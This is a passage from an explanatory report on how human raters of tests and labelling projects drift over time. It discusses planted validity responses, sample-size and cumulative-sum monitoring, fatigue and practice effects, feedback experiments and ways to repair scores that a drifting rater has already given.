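Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge had earlier used signed errors to study a longer period, covering three rounds of a multi-state test from 2016 to 2018. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises the work. In English, raters became slightly more severe on short answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point.

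That is reassuring about the final scores but less so about the raters, because opposite movements on different traits partly cancel when a programme adds them up. Written answers may also make up only part of a total score. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) points out that rater errors do little harm when a test has few written items, and more as their number grows. A preference or safety label has no multiple-choice scores alongside it to dilute the error. The comparison across years is also reliable only if the experts themselves kept to one standard. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge all worked for the scoring company, which has an interest in the findings, though they report drift as well as stability.

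Results from England look similar. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied severity drift on the national curriculum tests. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, summarise that study as finding no overall trend in severity but a lot of variation among individual raters. They also analysed geography and psychology exams for Ofqual, the exams regulator, and found no evidence of drift within a marking season.

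The National Assessment Agency's *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) reports how much markers drifted on the English writing test that 14-year-olds took in 2008. On the shorter task, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too severe and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, both groups had drifted towards the correct standard, with new markers half a mark more lenient and experienced markers a quarter of a mark. The markers knew that the agency was checking them and that they could lose the job if their results were poor, so their ordinary marking may have been less accurate than these figures suggest.

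Baird, Hayes and colleagues also describe a less steady pool. In a study of writing by 8,285 elementary school students, nine of ten raters became more severe within a single week. Individual raters can also change while the group stays stable. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014 and found that a rater's severity and consistency in one year were a poor guide to the next, so a programme needs to test its raters more than once.

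### How many planted responses does it take?

Suppose one rater's agreement with the expert scores falls from 85%, about the average in Palermo's data, to 75%. The programme wants an 80% chance of catching the fall and accepts a 5% risk of flagging a rater who has not changed. For a one-sided test, the number of planted responses is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 91

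The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If a rater scores 200 responses a day and 5% of them are planted, the rater scores ten planted responses a day and the test takes about nine days. By then the rater has also scored about 1,700 live responses, and has got wrong about 170 that they would previously have got right. Detecting a fall of half the size, from 85% to 80%, takes about 340 planted responses, or nearly seven working weeks.

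Most programmes would check sooner than nine days, but a weekly test uses only 50 planted responses, which cuts the chance of catching the fall in any one week to somewhat under 60%. If all 40 raters are steady, weekly tests at the 5% level will falsely flag about two of them each week on average, with an 87% chance of flagging at least one. If two of the 40 have fallen to 75%, the programme can expect about one correct alarm and two false ones a week.

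Agreement also discards information when the scale is long, because it treats an error of one mark the same as an error of six. Al-Bayatti and Jones (2005), in *The effect of sample size on increased precision in detecting errant marking*, instead used the size of the differences, on an English paper with 30 marks. By their calculation, a senior examiner needs to re-mark 13 scripts to detect a difference of two marks from an experienced marker, 15 from a teacher and 21 from a graduate without that background. However, each category rests on a single marker, and the calculation is flawed because it compares the average unsigned difference with zero. Even the experienced marker was typically 3.3 marks away from the senior examiner, so with enough scripts every marker would fail. The same data imply that detecting a two-mark shift towards severity or leniency would take up to 28 scripts for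 the experienced marker and up to 51 for the graduate, still far fewer than 91.

The threshold for action depends on cost as much as statistics. NCIEA lists what can follow when a rater falls below it: retraining, which may not work, rescoring of the rater's recent work, or dismissal. A programme short of raters will be tempted to relax the threshold. In 2007, markers of England's mathematics test for 14-year-olds could continue if their marks on ten scripts differed from the supervisor's by up to 20 out of 1,500. The next year, according to Tes' *Examiners allowed 8 times the mistakes* (2008), markers of the national tests could make up to eight times as many errors. Because the threshold changed, comparing the pass rates for the two years would reveal little about the raters.

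### Keeping a running total

A weekly test uses only that week's evidence, so a rater's poor week that falls just short of the threshold doesn't count towards the next week's result. A cumulative-sum chart instead keeps a running total from week to week. Factories have long used such charts to monitor production, and researchers had briefly tried them in educational measurement by 1999, according to Omar's *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*.

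Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, set out the version for outcomes that are either right or wrong, which hospitals use to monitor deaths after surgery. They advise against repeating a separate test for each period, because the false alarms accumulate. In their chart, the total after each new outcome is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *W*)

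*W* depends on the normal error rate, *p*₀, and the error rate that the programme is meant to detect, *p*₁. An error adds log(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀), and a correct score adds log((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)), which is negative. If *p*₀ is 15% and *p*₁ is 25%, each error adds 0.51 and each correct score subtracts 0.125. A rater who starts at zero and scores the first planted response wrongly, the next two correctly and the fourth wrongly reaches 0.77.

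While the rater stays at 85% agreement, the total tends to fall by about 0.03 per response and keeps returning to zero, whereas at 75% it tends to rise by about 0.03 per response. The total is not allowed to go below zero, because a long good record could then push it so low that the chart would take months to show that the rater had got worse. The programme raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, which it sets according to how many false alarms it can tolerate.

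The table compares approximate results for 40 raters who each score ten planted responses a day, five days a week. The results for the weekly test apply when the fall begins on a Monday.

| Method | False alarms per week if all 40 are steady | Average working days to catch a fall to 75% | Average working days to catch a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Running total, limit 3.4 | 2 | 8 | under 3 |
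| Running total, limit 5.5 | 0.2 | 14 | 4 |

With the same rate of false alarms, the chart detects the moderate fall only about a day sooner. It does much better on a collapse, because it can signal on a Wednesday instead of at the end of the week. A higher limit nearly eliminates false alarms but means a delay of almost three weeks in detecting the moderate fall. For a pool of 40, the higher limit is probably better if an alarm leads to rescoring or dismissal, and the lower one if it only prompts a supervisor to reread a few responses.

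The advantage is larger over charts with no memory, which react only when a single batch of results is extreme. On maintenance records for escalators, the cumulative chart in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) passed a strict limit by the sixteenth observation, while a chart without memory gave no alarm even at a much looser limit. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports the same weakness in runs of only 30 inspections, which is closer to the length of a scoring project.

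Gomon and colleagues also describe an adjustment for cases of unequal risk, such as older patients. It suits planted responses well because many raters score each one, so its error rate is known. The adjusted chart uses that rate as *p*₀ for the response and multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor each time, 1.89 in this example. An error then adds 0.59 on an easy response that only 5% of raters get wrong, and 0.33 on a hard one that 40% get wrong. A correct score takes off 0.04 on the easy response and 0.30 on the hard one. This makes a rater who happens to draw a difficult batch much less likely to set off the alarm. In Palermo's data, the responses explained over seven times as much of the variation as the raters did, so the adjustment seems well worth making.

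### The direction of the errors

A rater can drift a long way without any change in agreement. The rows below show invented results for one rater on a scale from 0 to 2, where every error is one point.

| Results on 100 planted responses | Too low | Correct | Too high | Agreement | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 85 | 8 | 85% | +0.01 |
| After becoming severe | 15 | 85 | 0 | 85% | −0.15 |
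| After becoming careless | 12 | 75 | 13 | 75% | +0.01 |

When the rater becomes severe, agreement and the unsigned error that Palermo used don't change, but a test on the average signed error would have an 80% chance of catching the severity after about 35 planted responses, less than four days' work. The signed error doesn't change when the rater becomes careless, and only agreement reveals the carelessness. A programme therefore needs to track both agreement and signed error. It can keep one running total for errors of any kind, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high. With three totals per rater, it should also raise the alarm limits, or false alarms will become more frequent.

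The signed error can also mislead at the ends of the scale. Bell, Bramley and colleagues (2007) note in *Quality control of examination marking* that an erratic marker can look biased on very easy or very hard questions, because no mark can go above the maximum or below zero. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 2, half the planted responses deserve a 2, 30% a 1 and 20% a 0. A careless rater who is one point out on a quarter of the responses at each score, with errors on the 1s split equally between too high and too low, has an average signed error of −0.075 and looks severe. Planting equal numbers of responses that deserve the highest and lowest scores removes this apparent bias, as does comparing the rater with others on the same responses.

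Bell and colleagues looked for a cheaper alternative to planted responses. If a computer assigns live answers to markers at random, all markers should give about the same average mark, so a supervisor can first check those whose averages differ. In simulations, this simple comparison ranked severe and lenient markers almost as well as a many-facet Rasch model. The comparison needs no expert scores, but it cannot detect drift that all markers share.

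### When planted responses mislead

Raters may learn to recognise the planted responses. Palermo's figures work out at about 35 validity responses per item, so a rater who scored 200 answers a day to a single item would see them all in three and a half days and then start seeing repeats. Raters in this programme usually qualified on several similar items, which spreads the repeats out. But a rater who remembers an unusual answer may also remember the score they gave it, or take extra care because they suspect a check. Their accuracy on planted responses would then stay high while their live scoring got worse. Adding new planted responses throughout the season reduces this risk. The programme can also compare each rater's accuracy on first and repeated encounters, since a gap suggests that the repeats no longer work as a test.

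Planting mostly clear responses makes raters look more accurate than they are. Panels agree more easily on scores for clear responses, so these are likely to end up in the planted set. Suppose 80% of live responses are clear and a rater scores 95% of them correctly, but scores only 60% of the remaining borderline responses correctly. Live accuracy is 88%. If the rater's standard then shifts and accuracy on borderline responses drops to 40%, live accuracy falls to 84%. A planted set with only clear responses would show 95% accuracy before and after the shift.

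Baird, Hayes and colleagues found that the planted samples in the English exams they studied were small, uneven in size and not random, so they represented neither the full set of answers nor any particular part of it, such as the answers near a grade boundary. Markers' severity on planted answers was also only moderately related to the severity their supervisors found on rereading, though that may be partly because the differences between markers were small.

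Palermo recommends including more of the responses that raters find difficult. Performance on these is noisier, so the programme would need more planted responses to detect drift. If a harder planted set lowers normal agreement to 70%, detecting a ten-point fall takes about 136 planted responses instead of 91. A random sample of live work, scored afterwards by experts, would measure accuracy most fairly. The programme could add extra borderline cases and analyse them separately. Labelling projects that look for harmful content also need extra planted cases, because a random sample would contain very few harmful ones.

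The expert score may be wrong. If 5% of the planted responses have the wrong expert score, a rater who is right 85% of the time will appear right about 81% of the time. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, point out that correct scores are harder to define under a holistic rubric, where the rater makes one overall judgement, than under an analytic rubric, which gives separate marks for separate elements. They compared two ways of checking 567 raters on 22 A-level exams, the main school-leaving exams in England. In one, the principal examiner set the correct marks in advance, and in the other, the rater's supervisor set them after seeing the rater's mark.

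| Type of rubric | Typical distance from the principal examiner's mark | Typical distance from the supervisor's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 1.4% of the maximum | 1.0% |
| Holistic | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Raters looked more accurate when they were judged against their supervisor's marks. This may be partly because they chose the scripts for that check themselves, but earlier experiments had also found that a second marker who can see the first mark tends to agree with it. More worryingly, when raters were judged against the principal examiner's marks, large differences between teams explained 16% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 6% for differences between raters within teams. Supervisors seem to have trained their teams to their own standards. If so, a supervisor who reread the team's work would be checking it against the same mistaken standard. Teams hardly mattered in Palermo's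 programme, where all raters received the same standardised training, either on site or through scripted videos.

Expert scores can also go out of date. A panel may not have foreseen a new kind of answer, or the programme may have changed its rubric since the panel met. Tracking raters' scores on each planted response helps the programme find such cases. If 30 of 43 raters have given a 1 from the first day where the panel gave a 2, the panel probably made a mistake. If raters agreed with the panel at first and moved away later, either they have drifted or the response now deserves a different score. A new panel can score the response without seeing the old score, but its members may also have drifted if they have been scoring alongside the other raters all season.

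## Speaking tests, classrooms and data annotation: fatigue and practice

Planted responses can show that a rater's accuracy has fallen, but not why. A tired rater needs a break, while one who has misunderstood the rubric needs retraining. Raters may also tire over a day and improve over a few weeks, so their accuracy can look steady because the two effects cancel out.

### Shifts and breaks on a speaking test

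The TOEFL iBT is an English test for people who want to study at English-speaking universities. Its speaking section records their answers for raters to score later. *A Study on The Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four working patterns, which differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length (continuous time on one task). The raters scored about 14,000 responses to four speaking tasks. About 39% of these (5,446) were validity responses, compared with 5% in the state testing programme.

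Accuracy was high overall. Raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate and consistent, and they also worked faster, so breaks may reduce output by less than the lost time suggests. A six-hour shift with three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency.

With so many validity responses, the number of raters is probably the main limit on precision. Suppose each pattern had 18 raters and 1,360 validity responses, and raters matched the expert score 85% of the time. Chance in the responses alone would give the difference between two patterns a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If underlying accuracy also varied from rater to rater, typically by five points, the standard error would be about 2.2. A gap of less than four points could then easily result from which raters happened to work each pattern.

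Comparisons between times of day are harder to interpret. In the state testing programme, evening-shift raters were slightly less accurate than day-shift raters, but people who take evening work may differ in other ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could greater caution, which would lead readers to clear fewer healthy cases and catch more cancers. Specificity alone can't distinguish fatigue from this kind of change in severity.

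### What practice adds to training

Davis (2016), in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, had 20 experienced English teachers score 100 TOEFL speaking responses in each of four sessions. In the first session, the teachers had exemplars but no rubric or training. They then studied the rubric, reviewed exemplars with explanations and practised on responses, seeing the expert score after each one. The other three sessions came after this training, and the whole study took about three weeks.

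Even before training, the teachers' severity and internal consistency met the usual standard for working language tests. Training increased their agreement with each other and with the expert scores. With further experience, their consistency improved little, but their agreement with the expert scores continued to rise somewhat. The thesis behind the article, *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, found little change in severity.

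Every teacher took the training, so some of the improvement after it may have come from practice on the 100 responses they had already scored. They also reviewed the rubric and exemplars at the start of each later session, which probably helped keep their severity steady. Raters who work for months without such reviews may behave differently.

### How accuracy can improve while severity drifts

A rater can become more accurate and more severe at the same time, because errors have two components:

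average squared error = (average signed error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a new rater's scores are right on average but scatter around the expert scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The average squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. After a month of practice, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, but the rater now scores 0.3 points too low on average. The average squared error is now 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, about half what it was.

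Individual scores are now better, but comparisons between months are worse. Over 1,000 responses, the new rater's scatter would move the monthly average by only about 0.03 points, while the practised rater's severity lowers it by 0.3. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is improving might therefore prefer the less accurate rater, as long as that rater's errors still average zero.

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied raters who scored the teaching of 458 middle school teachers over two years. Both the teaching and the raters could change, so the analysis had to separate two trends:

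score = quality of teaching on the lesson date − severity of the rater on the scoring date + noise

If raters score lessons live, the lesson date and the scoring date are always the same, so nobody can separate changes in teaching from changes in rating using the scores alone. Recordings solve this problem if raters don't score them in date order. The average scores below are invented.

| | Scored in June | Scored in December |
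|---|---|---|
| Lessons taught in October | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Lessons taught the following March | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Lessons taught in the same month score 0.3 points lower when scored in December than in June, so the raters have become stricter. In either scoring month, the March lessons score 0.1 points higher than the October ones, so the teaching has improved. If raters had scored only the October lessons in June and only the March lessons in December, the averages would be 4.0 and 3.8, and the teaching would appear to have got worse.

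In the real data, Casabianca and colleagues found only small trends in teaching quality. Rater drift was very large during the first days of scoring and continued for nearly two years. The raters did not converge on a common standard, and the model's estimates suggest they moved further apart. These trends still accounted for modest variation compared with the overall differences between raters and their errors on particular lessons. The large early changes are a good reason to treat a rater's first few days as practice and rescore that work later.

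### The pull of the previous score

The order of responses can also affect scores. Mignemi and colleagues' model, described earlier, allows for a contrast effect, in which a rater becomes stricter after a strong response. The opposite is assimilation, in which a high score raises the next one.

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) found assimilation in an English exam for university entrance in China. Over five days, 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 essays, on a 20-point scale. A computer distributed the essays at random, so the quality of earlier essays did not predict the quality of the next. The analysis also accounted for each student's results on other parts of the English test.

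The researchers then looked at how many of the rater's previous nine scores were high (16 or more). An essay that followed nine high scores received about 1.8 points more than one that followed none. Nine in a row occurred in only 0.2% of cases, so comparing four high scores with one is more realistic. That difference was about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

The effect of nine high scores compared with none ranged from almost zero to 4.5 points, depending on the rater. Only seven raters showed no clear effect. The effect tended to be smaller for raters with more experience of major exams, and larger for those whose scores more often differed from a colleague's by enough to require a third reading.

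Slow drift could produce the same pattern. If a rater is lenient all Tuesday morning, high scores will follow high scores even if no score affects the next. The model doesn't account for such changes because it gives each rater one severity for all five days. Zhao and colleagues report that neighbouring errors in their simplest model could be treated as independent, which counts equally against slow drift and against one score influencing the next. An earlier study by Attali, which they cite, is better evidence of such influence. It found a smaller effect when more time passed between ratings, as one would expect if raters' memory of the last essay were fading.

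The direction of the effect varies between studies. In older experiments, mostly with inexperienced raters, mediocre essays scored higher after poor essays than after good ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when experienced raters work quickly through similar essays. In Davis's summary of the speaking study, successive scores had small positive correlations. Davis also tested whether raters distinguished responses better when they compared two directly. They did worse than when they scored the same responses one at a time, perhaps because they had to remember the first recording while judging the second.

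Like a contrast effect, assimilation can look like drift, even on planted responses. The Chinese result implies that if the share of high scores in the live work rises from one in nine to four in nine, raters will score the same planted essay about 0.6 points higher. To avoid mistaking this for leniency, the programme can compare planted responses that followed similar runs of scores.

### When three annotators stop agreeing

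Labelling projects often have no expert scores, so researchers look at agreement between raters instead. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) examined 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Three students, all native speakers, labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500.

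The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that random labelling would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of labels. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, so reporting only that value would have hidden the decline.

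Agreement may have fallen because the students had stopped reading carefully. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. For those two, runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch onwards, which is when agreement fell.

But run length also depends on how common each label is. If the tweets are in random order and a careful rater gives label *i* to a share *p*ᵢ of them, then:

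expected run length = 1 ÷ (1 − sum of all *p*ᵢ²)

In the finished dataset, about 42% of tweets were neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an expected run of about 1.6 identical labels. If a later batch were 60% neutral, 28% negative and 12% positive, the expected run would be 1.8, even if the rater paid perfect attention. A platform should therefore compare each rater's runs with the length expected from that rater's own mix of labels.

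The students also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds between labels in training to under nine by the sixth batch. Most of the increase in speed came early, while agreement was still high, and the students had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed on than on the others. Agreement also didn't depend much on tweet length or on whether software had identified Setswana as the tweet's most likely language, but neither is a good measure of difficulty, because a short tweet in plain Setswana can still be ironic. The most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, which Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute partly to the indirect and ironic style of political comment in Setswana.

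The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly, and they recommend keeping each batch within a limited time window. But the gaps were much longer in later batches, averaging less than a day in the first two and over 20 days in the last, so anything else that changed between March and May could explain the pattern. Coursework is one possibility, since the fifth batch coincided with deadlines and tests. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would be a better test.

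The figure of 0.98 is also suspiciously high, because it means about 98% agreement between any two students on a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who finished the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and talking. If they were, their talking inflated the early agreement, and the later decline partly reflects a return to independent judgement. Labelling at the same time could then raise agreement without improving the labels. The study had only three annotators and no expert labels, so its data can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

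### Image labels with known answers

The CIFAR-10H picture-labelling data described earlier do have correct answers, and they cover far more workers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* compared each worker's accuracy on their first 100 pictures with their accuracy on their last 100. Of the 2,571 workers, 18 (0.7%) dropped by more than ten percentage points. If every worker had stayed at the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would have produced about one such drop. Less accurate workers' scores vary more by chance, so some of the 18 may not have changed. Several of the 18 were close to random guessing for most of the session. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the declines.

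The paper examined three workers closely, and each changed in a different way. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120, then recovered fully. The third, described earlier, improved before declining. Comparing halves would miss a worker whose early gains cancelled out later losses, so more than 18 workers may have changed.

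Attention checks caught only half of the 18. Each session included ten checks, and the pass mark was 75%, so a worker needed eight correct. A worker who is 95% accurate on the first five checks and 50% accurate on the last five would still have a 43% chance of passing. These checks can identify someone who guesses throughout, but they are a poor way to find someone who starts well and then loses concentration.

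These sessions covered only 200 easy pictures, and most people coped well. The results don't show how often raters tire during a full day of reading long chatbot answers, where a single judgement may take many minutes.

### What a labelling platform can log

A platform can record several possible signs of fatigue without any expert scores.

| Signal | Why it might indicate fatigue | Other explanations |
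|---|---|---|
| Shorter response times | The rater is skimming | Practice, or shorter items |
| Longer runs of one label | The rater is repeating a label without thinking | That label has become more common, or similar items are next to each other |
| A late position in the session | Errors may increase with time worked | Harder items come later in the queue |
| A long time since the last break | Concentration may fade | Raters who feel alert choose to keep working |

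Response time can easily mislead as a signal. In Davis's study, the most accurate raters generally took longer over decisions and reviewed exemplars more often than the least accurate. Among the Setswana annotators, speed had no clear relationship with agreement. Both can be true, because careful raters may work more slowly than careless ones while each rater speeds up with practice. A platform that flags everyone who gets faster will therefore flag many raters who are learning the job.

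Position in the session can be useful when a worker's pattern of accuracy is already known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* trained a system to pass each picture either to an image classifier or to a simulated worker whose accuracy followed a real worker's curve. For the worker who deteriorated after about 120 pictures, accounting for timing raised the combined system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The system still reached 93.3% without feedback on the worker's recent answers, so timing alone provided most of the gain. However, the simulated worker followed the same curve in training and testing, and a company can't assume that a real rater will tire at the same point in every session.

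None of these signals shows that a label is wrong. Nor can they separate tiredness from other effects of long work, such as distress from harmful material, which might change what raters prefer. To find out whether errors increase during a shift, a programme can plant expert-scored responses at random times and compare accuracy early and late in the day. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 80% between the first two hours and the last two, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of planted responses needed in each period is:

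*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 711

If 40 raters each score ten planted responses spread over an eight-hour day, they score about 100 in total in each two-hour period, and the test takes just over seven working days. Testing a single rater would take 284 working days. A programme can therefore find out whether its raters tire as a group, and shorten everyone's sessions if they do, long before it could tell which raters are affected.

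## The Golden State Examination: does feedback correct drift?

Shorter sessions may help a tired rater, but a rater whose standard has shifted needs to be told. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) describe giving raters feedback while they scored an essay for the Golden State Examination, a California test for high school students. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the table leaders, who each supervised a group of raters. The leaders interpreted the results and spoke to their raters.

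Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, cite the study as showing that seven in ten students would have scored one point lower on a five-point scale with the most severe rater than with the most lenient.

Over the five periods, the raters moved towards the group mean. Feedback may have caused this, but raters also gain practice and talk to each other, so they might have converged anyway. Hoskens and Wilson planned to test this with a control condition, but the comparison failed, which they blamed on contamination at the level of the table leaders. Such contamination can occur when a leader who has seen reports on drift uses that knowledge with every rater at the table, including those who should get no feedback. If feedback reduces a rater's deviation by 0.4 logits and the control raters get three-quarters of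 the benefit second-hand, the two groups will differ by only 0.1 logits. Assigning whole tables, including their leaders, to a single condition would reduce the problem, but the study would then need many tables.

Hoskens and Wilson also found signs that some raters favoured extreme scores or particular score categories, although these habits were hard to detect in such short periods. Telling a rater that they are too severe does not address either habit.

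### Why the group mean can be the wrong target

Suppose three raters score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points below the expert scores, for a mean severity of 0.6. If their leader tells each of them how far they are from the mean and they all adjust fully, all three end up 0.6 points too severe. Students now get the same score whoever reads their essay, which is fairer, but scores are as low on average as before, and the most accurate rater's error has tripled. A severity estimate centred on the group would have shown that rater as 0.4 points too lenient, so the leader would have advised a rater who was already too severe to become more so. Comparing the raters with expert scores would have prevented this by showing that all three were too severe.

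Some apparent movement towards the mean is due to chance. If true severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, half the variance in the estimates is noise. Raters with an estimate of 0.8 in one period will then average 0.4 in the next, even if their true severity hasn't changed. Table leaders who speak to the most extreme raters will therefore usually see an improvement, even if the conversations have no effect. Chance also moves other raters' estimates away from the mean, so it doesn't make the whole panel converge. The spread of the whole panel is therefore a better measure of success than the progress of the raters who were spoken to.

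### What later experiments found

A randomised control group helps separate the effect of feedback from regression to the mean, because its extreme raters also move back towards the mean. *Comparing the Rating Effectiveness of Personalized vs. Non-personalized Feedback to On-line Raters* (Volkov, Chang and colleagues, 2017) studied 30 underperforming raters from an English test that Canada uses for citizenship and immigration. Half scored speaking and half scored writing. For eight weeks, one group saw responses they had scored themselves alongside the benchmark raters' scores, a second saw only the benchmark scores, and a third received no feedback.

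Speaking raters who could compare their own scores agreed more with other raters after four or five weeks, but the gain didn't last long. Neither kind of feedback helped the writing raters. Each combination of skill and feedback had only five raters, so a change of 20 percentage points in one person's agreement would move the group's average by four points. The results are weak evidence that feedback works better for speaking than for writing.

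In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen (2022) randomly assigned a larger sample of 93 first-time raters to receive individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups ended up less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group, and raters who got feedback twice scored more consistently than those who got it once. The group that got feedback twice kept its improvement in severity, while the group that got it once kept its improvement in consistency. There is no obvious reason for this pattern.

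Showing raters the expert scores may not make them more accurate. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* reports an experiment in which 295 student and experienced teachers in Germany scored ten school texts. Some saw bar charts comparing their scores with the experts', either after each of the first five texts or in one summary after the fifth. On the last five texts, they were no more accurate than teachers who had practised without feedback, though they found the task more interesting. The study was designed to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The teachers' average scores were also close to the experts' from the start, which left little severity to correct. The study suggests that raters may need an explanation of the expert score before they change their standards.

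*Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments in which newly trained raters received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. Some read a written explanation of the correct score, and others saw a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Both groups became more accurate than raters without feedback, and the structured form worked at least as well as the written explanation.

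Explanations take time to write, so Attali proposes collecting them during normal scoring. The system picks some live responses, and a group of raters score and explain them. All other raters then score the same responses and immediately see a summary of what the first group said. This takes little enough extra work to do regularly, but the "correct" score comes from other raters. If the first group has drifted, everyone else will learn the drifted standard, just as they could on the Golden State Examination, so experts would need to check a sample. The programme would still need hidden validity responses, since a response that comes with feedback is no longer a hidden check for that rater.

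Raters ask for explanations. For *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 36 experienced raters from three ETS testing programmes by telephone. The raters wanted feedback that was immediate, short and specific about why a score was wrong. They valued hearing from scoring leaders in any form, and those with less experience wanted feedback more often. *Online standardisation*, from the English exams regulator Ofqual, concludes that examiners need to know whether they gave a mark for the intended reasons as well as whether it matched the expert score. A rater can match that score by luck, for example by missing one fault and penalising another twice.

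### How often to recalibrate

A programme can also have raters pass a calibration set again at regular intervals, which in the programmes McClellan describes means before every shift. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied whether raters need to calibrate that often for the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. Each of 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays of one of two types. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

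If a calibration set takes half an hour of an eight-hour shift, using it every third day instead of daily frees about 4% of raters' time. But the raters were experienced, the mix of essay scores differed from live work, and accuracy may have depended on the essay type. Results over three days are also weak evidence about drift over months. The study therefore supports skipping calibration for a day or two, but it doesn't support dropping it altogether.

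Retraining takes longer, and its benefit may not fully show up when a programme monitors live scoring. Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found that an extra session with a mentor raised new raters' accuracy by about six percent on calibration essays, but by less on the essays used to monitor their live scoring. They attribute the difference to successful gatekeeping. Raters who fail calibration don't go on to live scoring, so the monitoring data exclude raters' worst days whether or not they had extra training. If so, part of the benefit of training is that more raters pass calibration and can work.

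### Four ways to repair past scores

Feedback and retraining change only future scores. For scores a drifting rater has already given, a programme can have someone else rescore the responses, adjust the scores for the rater's estimated severity, give them less weight, or discard them. Which of these works depends on what went wrong.

| Remedy | One rater became severe | One rater became careless | All raters became severe together |
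|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Works | Works | Works only if the new raters kept the old standard |
| Subtracting severity | Works if the estimate fits the period | Does not help | Works only with expert scores or anchor items |
| Weighting by reliability | Can make scores worse | Helps if responses have several ratings | Does not help |
| Discarding | Works if other raters scored similar responses | Works under the same condition | Leaves no scores |

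Rescoring relies on the second judgement being better than the first. In the state testing example, one rater's agreement with expert scores fell from 85% to 75%. That rater scored about 1,700 live responses before the programme noticed, and about 425 of those scores are wrong. A replacement who is right 85% of the time would leave about 255 wrong, so the programme would need ten new readings for each net correction.

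Rescoring only one kind of result does harm. Suppose a lenient rater flagged 50 of 80 harmful responses. If a company rescored only the flagged responses, nobody would find the other 30, and every flag the second rater removed would lower the total further.

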